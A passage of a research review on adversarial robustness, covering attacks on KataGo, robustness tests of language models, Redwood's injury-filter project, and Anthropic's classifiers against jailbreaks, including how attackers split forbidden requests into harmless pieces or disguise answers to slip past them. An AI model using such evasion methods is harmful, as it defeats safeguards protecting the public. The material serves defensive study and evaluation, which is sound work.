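| Defence | Adversary | Familiar? | Visits by the program | Adversary's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New cyclic | No | 4,096 | 65 |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | No | 512 | 91 |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic from the first row | Yes | 4,096 | 3 |
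| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | "Gift" | Yes | 512 | 0 |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | New cyclic | No | 4,096 | 75 |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Same new cyclic | No | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds | From round eight | Yes | 300 | about 3 |
| Nine rounds | From round nine | No | 4,096 | 59 |
| Nine rounds | From round nine | No | 65,536 | 42 |
| Nine rounds | "Atari", trained separately | No | 512 | 81 |
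| Nine rounds | "Atari", trained separately | No | 4,096 | 4 |
| Transformer | Original | No | 512 | 2.5 |
| Transformer | Original after more training | No | 65,536 | 78 |

Both kinds of adversarial training worked well against familiar adversaries, but new adversaries beat every defended program. The nine rounds of training also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the undefended version won 66 per cent of games against the defended one. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because it has no fundamental trade-off between ordinary strength and robustness, so the drop in strength probably came from this way of training rather than from Go itself.

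Carlini and colleagues' warning about attacks that have not been adapted to the defence also applies to Go and other reinforcement-learning tasks. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) compared 432 versions of one attack on six defended agents in tasks other than Go. The strongest 5 per cent of versions against one agent overlapped little with the strongest 5 per cent against another.

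### Fixing positions without fixing the error

Most of the successful new attacks were cyclic too. Some adversaries built a large group inside the ring and others a very small one, and the "atari" adversary left many of its own stones open to immediate capture. Despite these differences, a person who has learned to capture the inner group in time can beat nearly all of these attacks, and novices learn this easily.

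KataGo seems to have learned responses to particular shapes instead of this general rule. Each patch fixed some of the errors, and the next search found others. Training on hand-made positions may still work well for a difficult opening that comes up by chance, because ordinary opponents don't look for the nearest variation that the training missed.

Wang and colleagues found signs that the first patch had at least changed the relevant part of the network. They compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, with the ring complete in one and open in the other. The activity differed strongly in a few places in one layer, and adversarial training had changed it in similar places. The patched network still lost to a slightly different cyclic attack.

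The "gift" attack is the main exception to the cyclic pattern. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. It makes this mistake although its network has an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule. A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had asked whether KataGo had one or two bugs that adversarial training could fix, or so many errors that a new adversary could always find another exploit. Later results are closer to the second, more worrying possibility, although most of the errors found so far belong to one family.

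It is less clear why the family exists. The transformer's losses show that the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. However, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, found a similar weakness in a convolutional network trained on a million games between strong human players, so self-play can't be the whole explanation. A shortage of cyclic positions in both self-play and human games may matter more.

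Ju and colleagues reduced the weakness by mixing convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 recorded games played by the original adversary, their measure of how often the attack would succeed fell from 70 to 24 per cent. They used the same games for both networks, so the result shows a gain only against a known attack.

### The attacker's bill

One can reply that no defence is perfect and that a good one only has to make attacks require too much computation. The defences did increase the computation needed. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train (a GPU-day is one day of work by one graphics processor of a fixed type). The adversary that beat the May 2024 version of KataGo took 3,671 in total, 65 per cent more, and won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, compared with 97 per cent for the original adversary. The adversary from the ninth round took 7,337 GPU-days, more than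 three times as many as the original, and won 59 per cent.

These totals include all the training from random parameters onward. An attacker who already has an earlier adversary needs much less compute. To beat the May 2024 version, Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary from 2023 for another 293 GPU-days, which is 0.7 per cent of the 41,511 GPU-days used to train that version of KataGo. Previous updates of this kind had taken about 1,100 GPU-days each, so the patches were not steadily increasing the compute needed for the next attack. They think chance and a slower training schedule explain at least part of the difference.

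The nine-round defence supports the reply better, at least when KataGo searches deeply. The "atari" adversary won over 60 per cent of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days of training, but after 1,401 GPU-days it won 4 per cent at 4,096 visits. Another separately trained adversary won 91 per cent at 512 visits and 5 per cent at 4,096. More training might not have helped, though the original adversary had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved. The ninth-round adversary, which built on all the earlier rounds, shows that attacks at high search levels existed.

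Defending against a known attack takes relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that a faster way to generate varied attacks could make a full defence possible. Such a method would also help attackers, who need only one attack that the defender has missed.

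KataGo has since moved to transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that they give much stronger analysis and misread complicated fights less often. These are improvements in ordinary play, where KataGo was already superhuman when the cyclic attack beat it. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues defeated had only 563 GPU-days of training, so its losses don't establish how the new networks would do. Finding out would require training a new adversary against them.

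## Language tasks: unfamiliar domains and altered wording

A language model, a network trained to predict text, can be asked to decide whether a review is favourable or which illness fits a list of symptoms. It may answer wrongly because the subject is new to it or because someone has altered the wording to mislead it. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) reviewed research on both problems in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* and called transfer between them "relatively underexplored". Later comparisons suggest that models that do well on unfamiliar text usually do well on altered text too, but nearly all these comparisons used ready-made alterations instead of searching for ones that fool the model being tested.

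### Two kinds of test

Researchers test a model in an unfamiliar domain by giving it ordinary text from a source unlike its training data. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes models trained to judge film reviews by experts that did worse on long reviews by ordinary viewers. It also describes models trained to answer questions about Wikipedia that struggled with newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. These are natural distribution shifts because nobody chose the texts to cause errors.

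Researchers test a model on altered wording by changing letters or words in a text it handles correctly until it makes a mistake. *MSCR* (2025) gives an example in which replacing "Josh" with "he" in a school maths problem made a 70-billion-parameter model answer incorrectly.

A changed word is easy to notice, unlike a small change to pixels, so attacks on text have no natural perturbation budget. The usual rule is that the meaning must stay the same, but this is hard to enforce. Wang, Wang and Yang cite research showing that many altered sentences no longer have the same correct answer, or have answers that people disagree about. A model can then be marked wrong for a correct answer.

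Many researchers test models on a fixed collection of adversarial examples instead of running a new search against each model. The best known collection, AdvGLUE, applies 14 attack methods to a standard set of language tasks, and people checked the resulting examples. AdvGLUE++ is a much larger successor. Scores on fixed collections like these don't measure how a model would fare against a new search.

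### More data, filtered data and random edits

Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, changed the training data of two early language models and measured the effect on both kinds of test. One model did natural language inference, which means deciding whether a first sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The other answered questions by picking out words from a passage. The researchers compared ordinary training with four alternatives:

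- adding other datasets for the same task
- augmentation, here with randomly edited copies of the training examples
- debiasing, which changes the training method so that the model relies less on superficial clues
- filtering, which removes the 90 per cent of examples that are easiest to answer from such clues

In the table, "altered" is accuracy on ordinary test questions after six kinds of ready-made edits. The last column gives the average number of attempts an adversarial search needed to fool the model. The other columns are percentages.

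| Task | Training | Ordinary test | Unfamiliar tests | Altered | Attempts to fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Ordinary | 89.6 | 61.7 | 79.7 | 53.6 |
| Inference | More datasets | 87.8 | 63.3 | 80.0 | 54.4 |
| Inference | Augmentation | 87.2 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 55.1 |
| Inference | Debiasing | 81.8 | 63.4 | 80.1 | 54.8 |
| Inference | Filtering | 62.6 | 65.8 | 64.3 | 51.1 |
| Questions | Ordinary | 63.8 | 32.9 | 59.5 | 19.6 |
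| Questions | More datasets | 65.1 | 42.7 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Questions | Augmentation | 63.8 | 32.4 | 60.5 | 21.9 |
| Questions | Debiasing | 64.6 | 34.3 | 60.6 | 20.4 |
| Questions | Filtering | 49.6 | 21.4 | 47.4 | 19.2 |

Training a question-answering model on five more datasets raised its accuracy in unfamiliar domains by nearly 10 points. Its accuracy on altered questions rose by only 1.4 points, about as much as on unaltered ones, so the model improved slightly at the task but remained as sensitive to the edits. However, the adversarial search needed 12 per cent more attempts, which suggests a modest gain in resistance. Augmentation made the search equally hard but slightly lowered accuracy in unfamiliar domains.

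Filtering mainly made the model worse at the inference task, and only slightly easier to fool. It raised accuracy on unfamiliar tests by 4 points and lowered accuracy on altered text by 15, which seems to show a conflict between the two kinds of robustness. But it also lowered ordinary accuracy by 27 points, and the filtered model did slightly better on altered text than on unaltered text. The search needed only about 5 per cent fewer attempts than before filtering.

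The 4-point gain also came entirely from HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words although the first does not imply the second. For example, "the nurse beside the teacher sang" does not imply "the teacher sang". On the other seven tests, the average hardly changed. Filtering had removed many examples in which shared words were enough to predict the answer, so the model relied less on that spurious feature. The gain is therefore weak evidence that filtering helps with new subject matter. In question answering, where the unfamiliar tests did cover new subjects such as biomedicine, filtering lowered accuracy by more than 11 points.

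The filtered models also had only a tenth of the data, which may explain much of their poor performance. To separate the two effects, Gokhale and colleagues trained handwritten-digit classifiers on filtered and random sets of the same size. The random sets gave higher accuracy on unfamiliar digits. As either kind of set grew, accuracy on unfamiliar digits and resistance to attacks tended to rise together, so the amount of data is a plausible cause of both.

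### Three models and two ways of cleaning up text

In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) compared three larger models: Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B. They tested unfamiliar domains with product reviews from Flipkart, an Indian online shop, and medical cases from the DDXPlus dataset. They tested altered wording with AdvGLUE++ and PromptRobust, which changes the instructions a model receives.

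Neither defence involves retraining the model. One, designed to counter attacks, prompts the model to inspect the text for suspicious parts and repair them before answering. The other, designed for unfamiliar text, prompts it to rewrite the text in the style of some examples. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Defence | PromptRobust | AdvGLUE++ | Flipkart | DDXPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
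| Llama 2 7B | None | 70.7 | 44.1 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | Inspection | 61.5 | 45.3 | 77.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Rewriting | 70.3 | 51.7 | 67.3 | 60.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 77.4 | 50.0 | 75.7 | 21.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | Inspection | 58.3 | 42.8 | 80.5 | 19.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | Rewriting | 80.9 | 48.8 | 75.2 | 16.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | None | 80.2 | 49.6 | 80.7 | 37.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Inspection | 85.5 | 48.4 | 84.7 | 43.6 |
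| Mixtral 8x7B | Rewriting | 69.2 | 55.4 | 85.0 | 41.0 |

Yang and colleagues report that the two kinds of robustness had a neutral correlation in the smaller Llama, a negative one in the larger Llama and a positive one in Mixtral. Each "correlation" is the slope of a line fitted to the results of three or four strategies on one model. They tried the fourth strategy, a version of inspection adapted to unfamiliar text, only on Flipkart and DDXPlus. Before fitting the line, they rescaled each test so that the worst strategy scored 0 and the best 1. As a result, Mixtral's range of about 4 points on Flipkart counted as much as a range of 23 points on DDXPlus.

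A single result can decide the sign of such a slope. The researchers acknowledge that the negative slope depends heavily on inspection, which lowered the larger Llama's score by 19 points on PromptRobust and raised it by 5 on Flipkart. The neutral slope may be due to misprints. The researchers report that the smaller Llama with rewriting had an accuracy of 60 per cent on DDXPlus but a recall of 16 per cent, although accuracy and recall match for every other result on that test. The same model's undefended Flipkart score has a similar mismatch.

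The samples were small too, with 300 Flipkart reviews and 100 medical cases. With 100 cases, chance alone can move a score by 7 to 10 points. The altered texts were ready-made, so nobody searched for wording that would defeat these models or their defences. The results mainly show how well each model followed instructions to clean up text. Rewriting sometimes changed the meaning, for example by making a sentence sound more positive, which can spoil a test of whether a review is favourable.

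### Common causes in 121 models

A much larger comparison found a clear positive correlation. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested 121 language models on AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++. They also rewrote short texts in unusual styles, such as Shakespearean English, or added typing errors, and asked the models to judge the tone. Across models, the scores on attacks and on restyled text had a correlation of 0.75 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 0.83).

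Weak models account for part of this correlation. Among the 20 models with the highest overall scores, it is only about 0.52. Individual models can also score well on one kind of test and poorly on the other. Llama 3.2 3B scored 86.2 on restyled text, nearly as high as much larger models, but 43.9 on attacks, where most of those larger models scored above 60.

General capability is a likely common cause of both kinds of robustness. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models differ mainly in size. Between 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, the score on attacks rose from 52.2 to 65.1 and the score on restyled text from 66.4 to 82.4. Between 4 and 27 billion, each rose by less than 5 points. But Deniz and colleagues did not correct for accuracy on unaltered text, which researchers had done for the 204 image classifiers, so it is unclear how much of either gain came simply from the larger models being better at the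 tasks.

Two other features of the data make the correlation harder to interpret. On one inference task with two possible answers, the 20 models in the detailed results scored 78 to 96 per cent on AdvGLUE but only 42 to 58 per cent on AdvGLUE++, about as well as guessing. AdvGLUE++, the larger collection, may also contain many sentences whose right answer changed with the wording.

The other is a collapse in scores after distillation, in which developers train a small model to copy a larger one's outputs. Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.9 on attacks and 79.4 on restyled text. A version distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.6 and 10.0. Deniz and colleagues argue that copying made the model overconfident, so small changes flipped its answers. But guessing would score at least 33 per cent on these tasks, so a score of 2.6 probably means the model often failed to give a usable answer.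 Such a failure would lower both scores and strengthen the correlation without being evidence of transfer.

Medical questions are a counterexample to the general pattern. In *CLINIC* (2025), models specialised in medicine did well when researchers subtly reworded the questions but poorly on clinical information that was new to them. However, *CLINIC* scored the reworded questions by how similar a model's answers were, so a model that was consistently wrong could still score well.

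### Ordinary faults in the newest models

Capability seems to explain less when models work as agents, using tools over many steps. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, on professional and office tasks. They removed information, added irrelevant material or inserted errors, while keeping each task solvable. The faults were realistic, such as an outdated procedure or a wrong tool description, and the researchers did not search for the most damaging ones.

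The models lost an average of 22 per cent of their score on one set of tasks and 26 per cent on the other. More capable models tended to lose less, and the three most capable lost less than half as much as the rest on average, but the trend was weak and not statistically significant. With ten models and 25 tasks in each set, the study could easily miss a moderate effect of capability. It does show that general capability is an unreliable guide to how well a particular model handles faulty information. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differ by one point on the capability index that Xu and colleagues used, yet on the professional tasks they lost 4 and 47 per cent respectively.

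### Searching against the model under test

None of these studies made the most direct comparison, which would test today's strongest models on unfamiliar subjects and also run a new search against each of them. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran only the search, using older models that they trained to classify text. For each text, they searched for ten tokens (words or pieces of words) that would change the model's answer when added to the end.

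Larger models were harder to attack on some tasks but not others. When models classified film reviews, the attack success rate on reviews they had originally classified correctly fell from nearly 100 per cent for a model with 7.6 million parameters to under 20 per cent for one with about 12 billion. In spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When models had to pick the longer of two words, size made no clear difference to robustness, although the largest model was considerably more accurate than the smallest on unaltered text. A model can therefore be more capable without being more resistant to adversarial search, at least if it has had no training against attacks.

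*MSCR* found a similar gap on maths problems. Three open models each solved about 94 per cent of a set of school problems. When *MSCR* searched for one damaging word replacement in each problem, the models solved 55, 68 and 76 per cent. The model that fell to 55 per cent was also the weakest on a harder set of unaltered problems, so the school problems may have been too easy to reveal a difference in ability.

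Some of these failures may have been chance errors. The models' answers were partly random, and the search tried one replacement after another until an answer was wrong. If a model gives a wrong answer by chance 1 per cent of the time, there is a 26 per cent chance of at least one error across 30 harmless replacements. Asking the unaltered question the same number of times would show how much the wording mattered.

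Chance errors of this kind explain less of the drop in accuracy when the researchers gave the altered problems to two commercial models that the search had not targeted. Accuracy on the school problems fell by 16 points for OpenAI's o3 and 17 for GPT-4o, though replacements that changed a problem's meaning could account for part of the drop. *Seirênes* (2026) trained an adversary against a small model. The adversary learned to write hints that begin with a valid step and then introduce a false one, and these hints also misled stronger proprietary models.

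## A story filter that rarely failed and could still be beaten in minutes

Few studies of language models combine a large sample of ordinary text with a deliberate search for the same model's failures. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, did both with a filter meant to keep injuries out of machine-written stories. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports that the filter missed about one injury in 1,200 in ordinary samples, and that adversarial training did not measurably change this rate. The training doubled the time people needed to find a failure, but only from 13 minutes to 26.

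The researchers' goal is high-stakes reliability, which means that a system never fails catastrophically in deployment while still doing its job well. A high-stakes setting has a measure of average performance and a definition of catastrophic failure. The researchers assume that people can recognise a catastrophe in any example they examine, and that they might check tens of thousands of outputs during training but could not check hundreds of millions after release. Because very low failure rates are hard to measure, the researchers propose measuring the failure rate on examples designed to cause failures and the difficulty of finding a new failure instead.

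### The task and the threshold

A text generator reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth. The fourth sentence counts as a catastrophe if it introduces a new injury to a person or animal, or reveals that an earlier injury was worse than it seemed. An injury is anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. About 2.4 per cent of the generator's sentences were catastrophes. A smaller model, the classifier, scores each sentence from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain an injury. If the score is too high, the system discards the sentence and tries again, up to 100 times.

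The researchers set the classifier's threshold at about 0.002, well below the obvious choice of 0.5, so it rejected a sentence if it estimated even a 0.2 per cent chance of an injury. This discarded about a quarter of all harmless sentences, which hardly mattered because the generator could write another. Human raters preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones about 49 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no loss of quality.

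### Three rounds of attacks

The baseline classifier learned from 166,210 labelled examples, about a tenth of them injurious. The researchers then attacked it in three rounds and added the results to its training data:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, trying to describe an injury that the classifier would score below 0.05.
- The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these examples, and the researchers kept 12,514 paraphrases that got past the classifier.
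- Contractors made 4,904 more with a rewriting tool, which highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements, ranked by how far each would lower it.

Each time, the researchers removed an equal number of ordinary examples so that every classifier trained on the same amount of data. By the end, about 11 per cent of the data came from attacks. Even the baseline had some adversarial training, because the method used for all the classifiers also slightly changed the training inputs to improve robustness.

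### Two misses before and two after

To measure ordinary failures, the researchers collected 100,033 new examples, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The baseline and final classifiers each missed two of these, and the classifier trained on only the handwritten attacks missed three.

Two misses in 2,447 is a rate of 0.08 per cent, but the true rate could be very different. If m is the average number of misses in a test of this size, the largest value of m compatible with seeing only two, at the upper end of a 95 per cent interval, solves

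$$e^{-m}\Big(1 + m + \frac{m^2}{2}\Big) = 0.025$$

which gives m = 7.2. The same calculation at the lower end gives 0.24. Dividing by 2,447 gives a range of 0.01 to 0.30 per cent for each classifier, so the final classifier could be many times better than the baseline, or many times worse.

The test set was too small to show a statistically significant improvement even if the final classifier had missed nothing. The two classifiers would then have differed on only two sentences, both in the final classifier's favour, and two equally good classifiers that differ on two sentences would produce that result one time in four. Meeting the usual standard of evidence would take at least six differences, all in the final classifier's favour, and so a test set about three times as large. Detecting a halving of the miss rate would take on the order of a million labelled examples.

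The baseline and final classifiers both missed a vague remark about remembering a past life, which only technically implies a death. The baseline also missed a clear reference to a character who had died. The final classifier caught that reference but missed an ambiguous one that the baseline had caught, in which someone "didn't look so good" at a previous meeting. Ziegler and colleagues also compared the classifiers at looser thresholds, where all of them missed more injuries, and still saw no meaningful difference. This comparison is more sensitive than one based on two misses per classifier, and it suggests that adversarial training did not greatly help or harm the classifier on ordinary stories.

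### Minutes to a failure

For the adversarial half of the comparison, contractors tried to write passages containing injuries that the classifiers would accept at the cautious threshold. They didn't know which classifier they were attacking. The table shows the average number of minutes per success, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Attack | Baseline classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
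| By hand | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| With the rewriting tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to beat the classifier, with or without the tool. But contractors with the tool took only slightly longer to beat the final classifier than contractors without it had taken to beat the baseline, so the tool cancelled most of the gain.

Finding a failure by chance would take far longer. The researchers estimate that about 3 in 100,000 of the sentences accepted by the baseline classifier contained an injury, so someone sampling them at random would read about 33,000 on average before finding one. Unlike a random reader, contractors could rewrite both the story and its ending, and many of the failures they found were texts that the generator would hardly ever produce.

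The final classifier caught most of the examples contractors wrote against earlier versions. Examples written against the final classifier fooled the earlier versions nearly as often, so most of its remaining weaknesses were probably ones that the earlier versions also had and that training had not fixed.

These remaining failures also seemed milder. One researcher rated the severity of ten examples per classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The worst example that fooled the baseline revealed that a character had lost a hand. The worst that fooled the final classifier described a woman meeting her father in the afterlife, which implies that he had died too.

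Time to failure can reveal differences that random sampling misses. The contractors produced more than a thousand confirmed failures, enough to measure the average time to find one with the tool to within a few minutes. But the result depends on who is searching and what they count as success. The labellers had to answer yes or no to whether an example contained an injury, so many borderline cases counted as failures, and a stricter definition would have lengthened the times. On the other hand, the contractors' mild examples made the classifier look safer than it was. One of the researchers took about an hour to get past it with a passage in which a man's heart explodes and he dies instantly.

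### The researchers' second thoughts

In a follow-up post from Ziegler's team, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, dmz (2022) called the tone of Redwood's original announcement "too positive" and reported another blatant failure, which took about 40 minutes to find. In that example, a character's eyes explode and he dies, but the classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10 per cent.

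A commenter found that GPT-3 recognised this death when prompted to work through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that this was unsurprising, because the example came from an attack on a different model.

The classifier apparently learned little from the attacks. At a threshold of 0.5, it labelled more than 99 per cent of held-out examples from the rewriting tool as harmless, although most contained injuries. dmz suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising the style of the attacks and flagging it more readily. Many contractors found simple tricks and reused them, and the team updated the classifier only once during the final round.

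This could explain why the training had no visible effect on ordinary stories. If the classifier had been updated frequently, it would have learned to catch anything that looked like an attack, and contractors would have had to write examples that resembled ordinary fiction. Training on those examples might have reduced failures on ordinary stories too, much as training against adversaries limited to believable traffic helped driving policies. Redwood did not test this, and in Go, KataGo was still vulnerable to new attacks after nine rounds of attack and defence.

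dmz also doubts that the project shows adversarial training can't work. The classifier was small, with 304 million parameters, and the instructions rewarded contractors for borderline injuries instead of blatant ones. The task may have been a poor model of the dangers that most concern the team, because a classifier can miss an injury simply by misunderstanding a sentence. A catastrophe such as hacking a data centre requires skill, so a system able to cause one should also be able to learn to avoid it. For its next experiments, the team chose simpler tasks that a computer could check, partly to study relaxed adversarial training, which does not require a complete example of a failure.

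### Classifiers around chat models

AI companies now use similar classifiers to protect chat models from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help with requests it would normally refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content and had a language model generate training examples from it. They trained one classifier to check users' messages and another to check the chat model's answers as it writes them.

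They were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, single methods that get detailed answers to nearly every question on a dangerous subject. They offered up to $15,000 for one that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total, and no submission got the model to answer all ten questions in even half the detail of an unprotected model. However, this prototype would have refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. Rejecting a quarter of harmless sentences was acceptable for Redwood's filter because the generator tried again, but a chat user whose harmless question is rejected gets no answer.

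A later version increased refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. It blocked 95 per cent of attacks kept out of its training, compared with 14 per cent for the model without classifiers. Those attacks were prepared in advance, not found by searching against the new version.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacks that further searching found. Attackers split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, or told the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". The answer then looked harmless to a classifier that received it without the question. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange, and later put another in front of it that needed less computation. In the newest version, this first stage is a simple formula applied to the chat model's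 internal activity, and it passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a second classifier.

In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Classifiers | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals in ordinary traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073 |
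| One for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036 |
| Two stages, using internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050 |

One participant took 30 hours to find the only high-risk vulnerability in the newest system, out of an estimated 1,736 hours spent by all participants. Nobody in the programme found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions. Against the oldest system in the table, participants had found four, after an average of 27 hours each.

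These comparisons also rest on small numbers. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but about 12 per cent of the time they would produce one or none. The newest system is probably harder to break than the oldest, but the counts are too small to show whether it differs from the two in between.

The refusal figures also mostly reflect false alarms rather than misses like Redwood's two. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how often ordinary users receive dangerous answers by accident. Their results show that a defence can become harder to attack without refusing more harmless requests, but not whether it also prevents more accidental failures.

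Developers still have to choose how many false alarms to accept. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic widened the "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests that its classifiers block as a precaution, much as Redwood had lowered its threshold. Anthropic judged the model's cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update in August meant that biology questions triggered a switch to a weaker model about 85 per cent less often.

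Attackers' skill matters as much for these systems as it did for Redwood's. Participants in Anthropic's programme found no universal jailbreak for the first two-stage system, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also uses experts. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), they found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but finding one for biological misuse took 10 minutes in one system and more than 7 hours in another released six months later.

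In data from a public competition, general capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI attributes the differences mainly to the effort companies put into their defences. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. For attacks like these, computing power may be a better measure of an attacker's effort than hours of expert work.

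## Chat models: forecasting rare failures and paying for attacks

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and they rely on this training even when they add a separate filter. The training can fail when an ordinary user phrases a request in an unlucky way, or when an attacker searches for phrasing that defeats it. Researchers study the chance failures by sampling many answers and forecasting how bad the worst query will be. They study attacks by measuring how much computation a successful one takes.

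### The chance that one query fails

A chat model's answers are partly random, so a query that nearly always gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore give each query x an elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer o shows some behaviour B:

$$p(x) = \Pr_{o \sim M(x)}[\,o \text{ shows } B\,]$$

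Here M(x) is the distribution of the model's answers to x. The failure rate is the average of p(x) over ordinary queries, and it can be low even if p(x) is much higher for a few of them.

Small elicitation probabilities are common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 plainly harmful, undisguised requests. When Meta's Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent. For Olmo 3 7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. Another model judged the answers, and its mistakes matter a great deal in samples this large. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one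 answer to 63 per cent of requests even if every answer were harmless.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues needed fewer answers because they used importance sampling, which O'Kelly and colleagues had used for rare crashes. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then corrected their estimates for the change. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 answers with a tenth to a twentieth as many.

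### Forecasting the worst query

A developer who has tested 1,000 queries may want to know how high the elicitation probability will be for the worst of 100,000. Let Q(n) be the value that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the largest value to expect among n queries. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of queries scoring above ψ, falls approximately in a straight line:

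$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

The slope a is negative. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts a line like this for many distributions. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n and solving gives the forecast:

$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad Q(n) = e^{-e^{-\psi(n)}}$$

Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test.

Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then shrinks the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 at 100 queries to 4 at 1,000, 2.67 at 10,000 and 1.78 at 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore 10^−1.78, or 1.7 per cent. A user who repeated that query would get the harmful answer about once in 60 tries, compared with about once in 10,000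 for the worst queries in the test.

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, so the largest extrapolation was nearly three orders of magnitude. For harmful requests, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent when they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from 900. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were large. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

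To save computation, in most of these tests the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller test, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In 75 per cent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

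### Which queries a forecast covers

A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote the harmful queries, 100,000 about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A second set, closer to ordinary use, consisted of 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up as, say, a sales or medical assistant. The researchers combined these prompts with multiple-choice questions about a model seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, and forecast the highest probability of a bad choice with an average error of 0.05.

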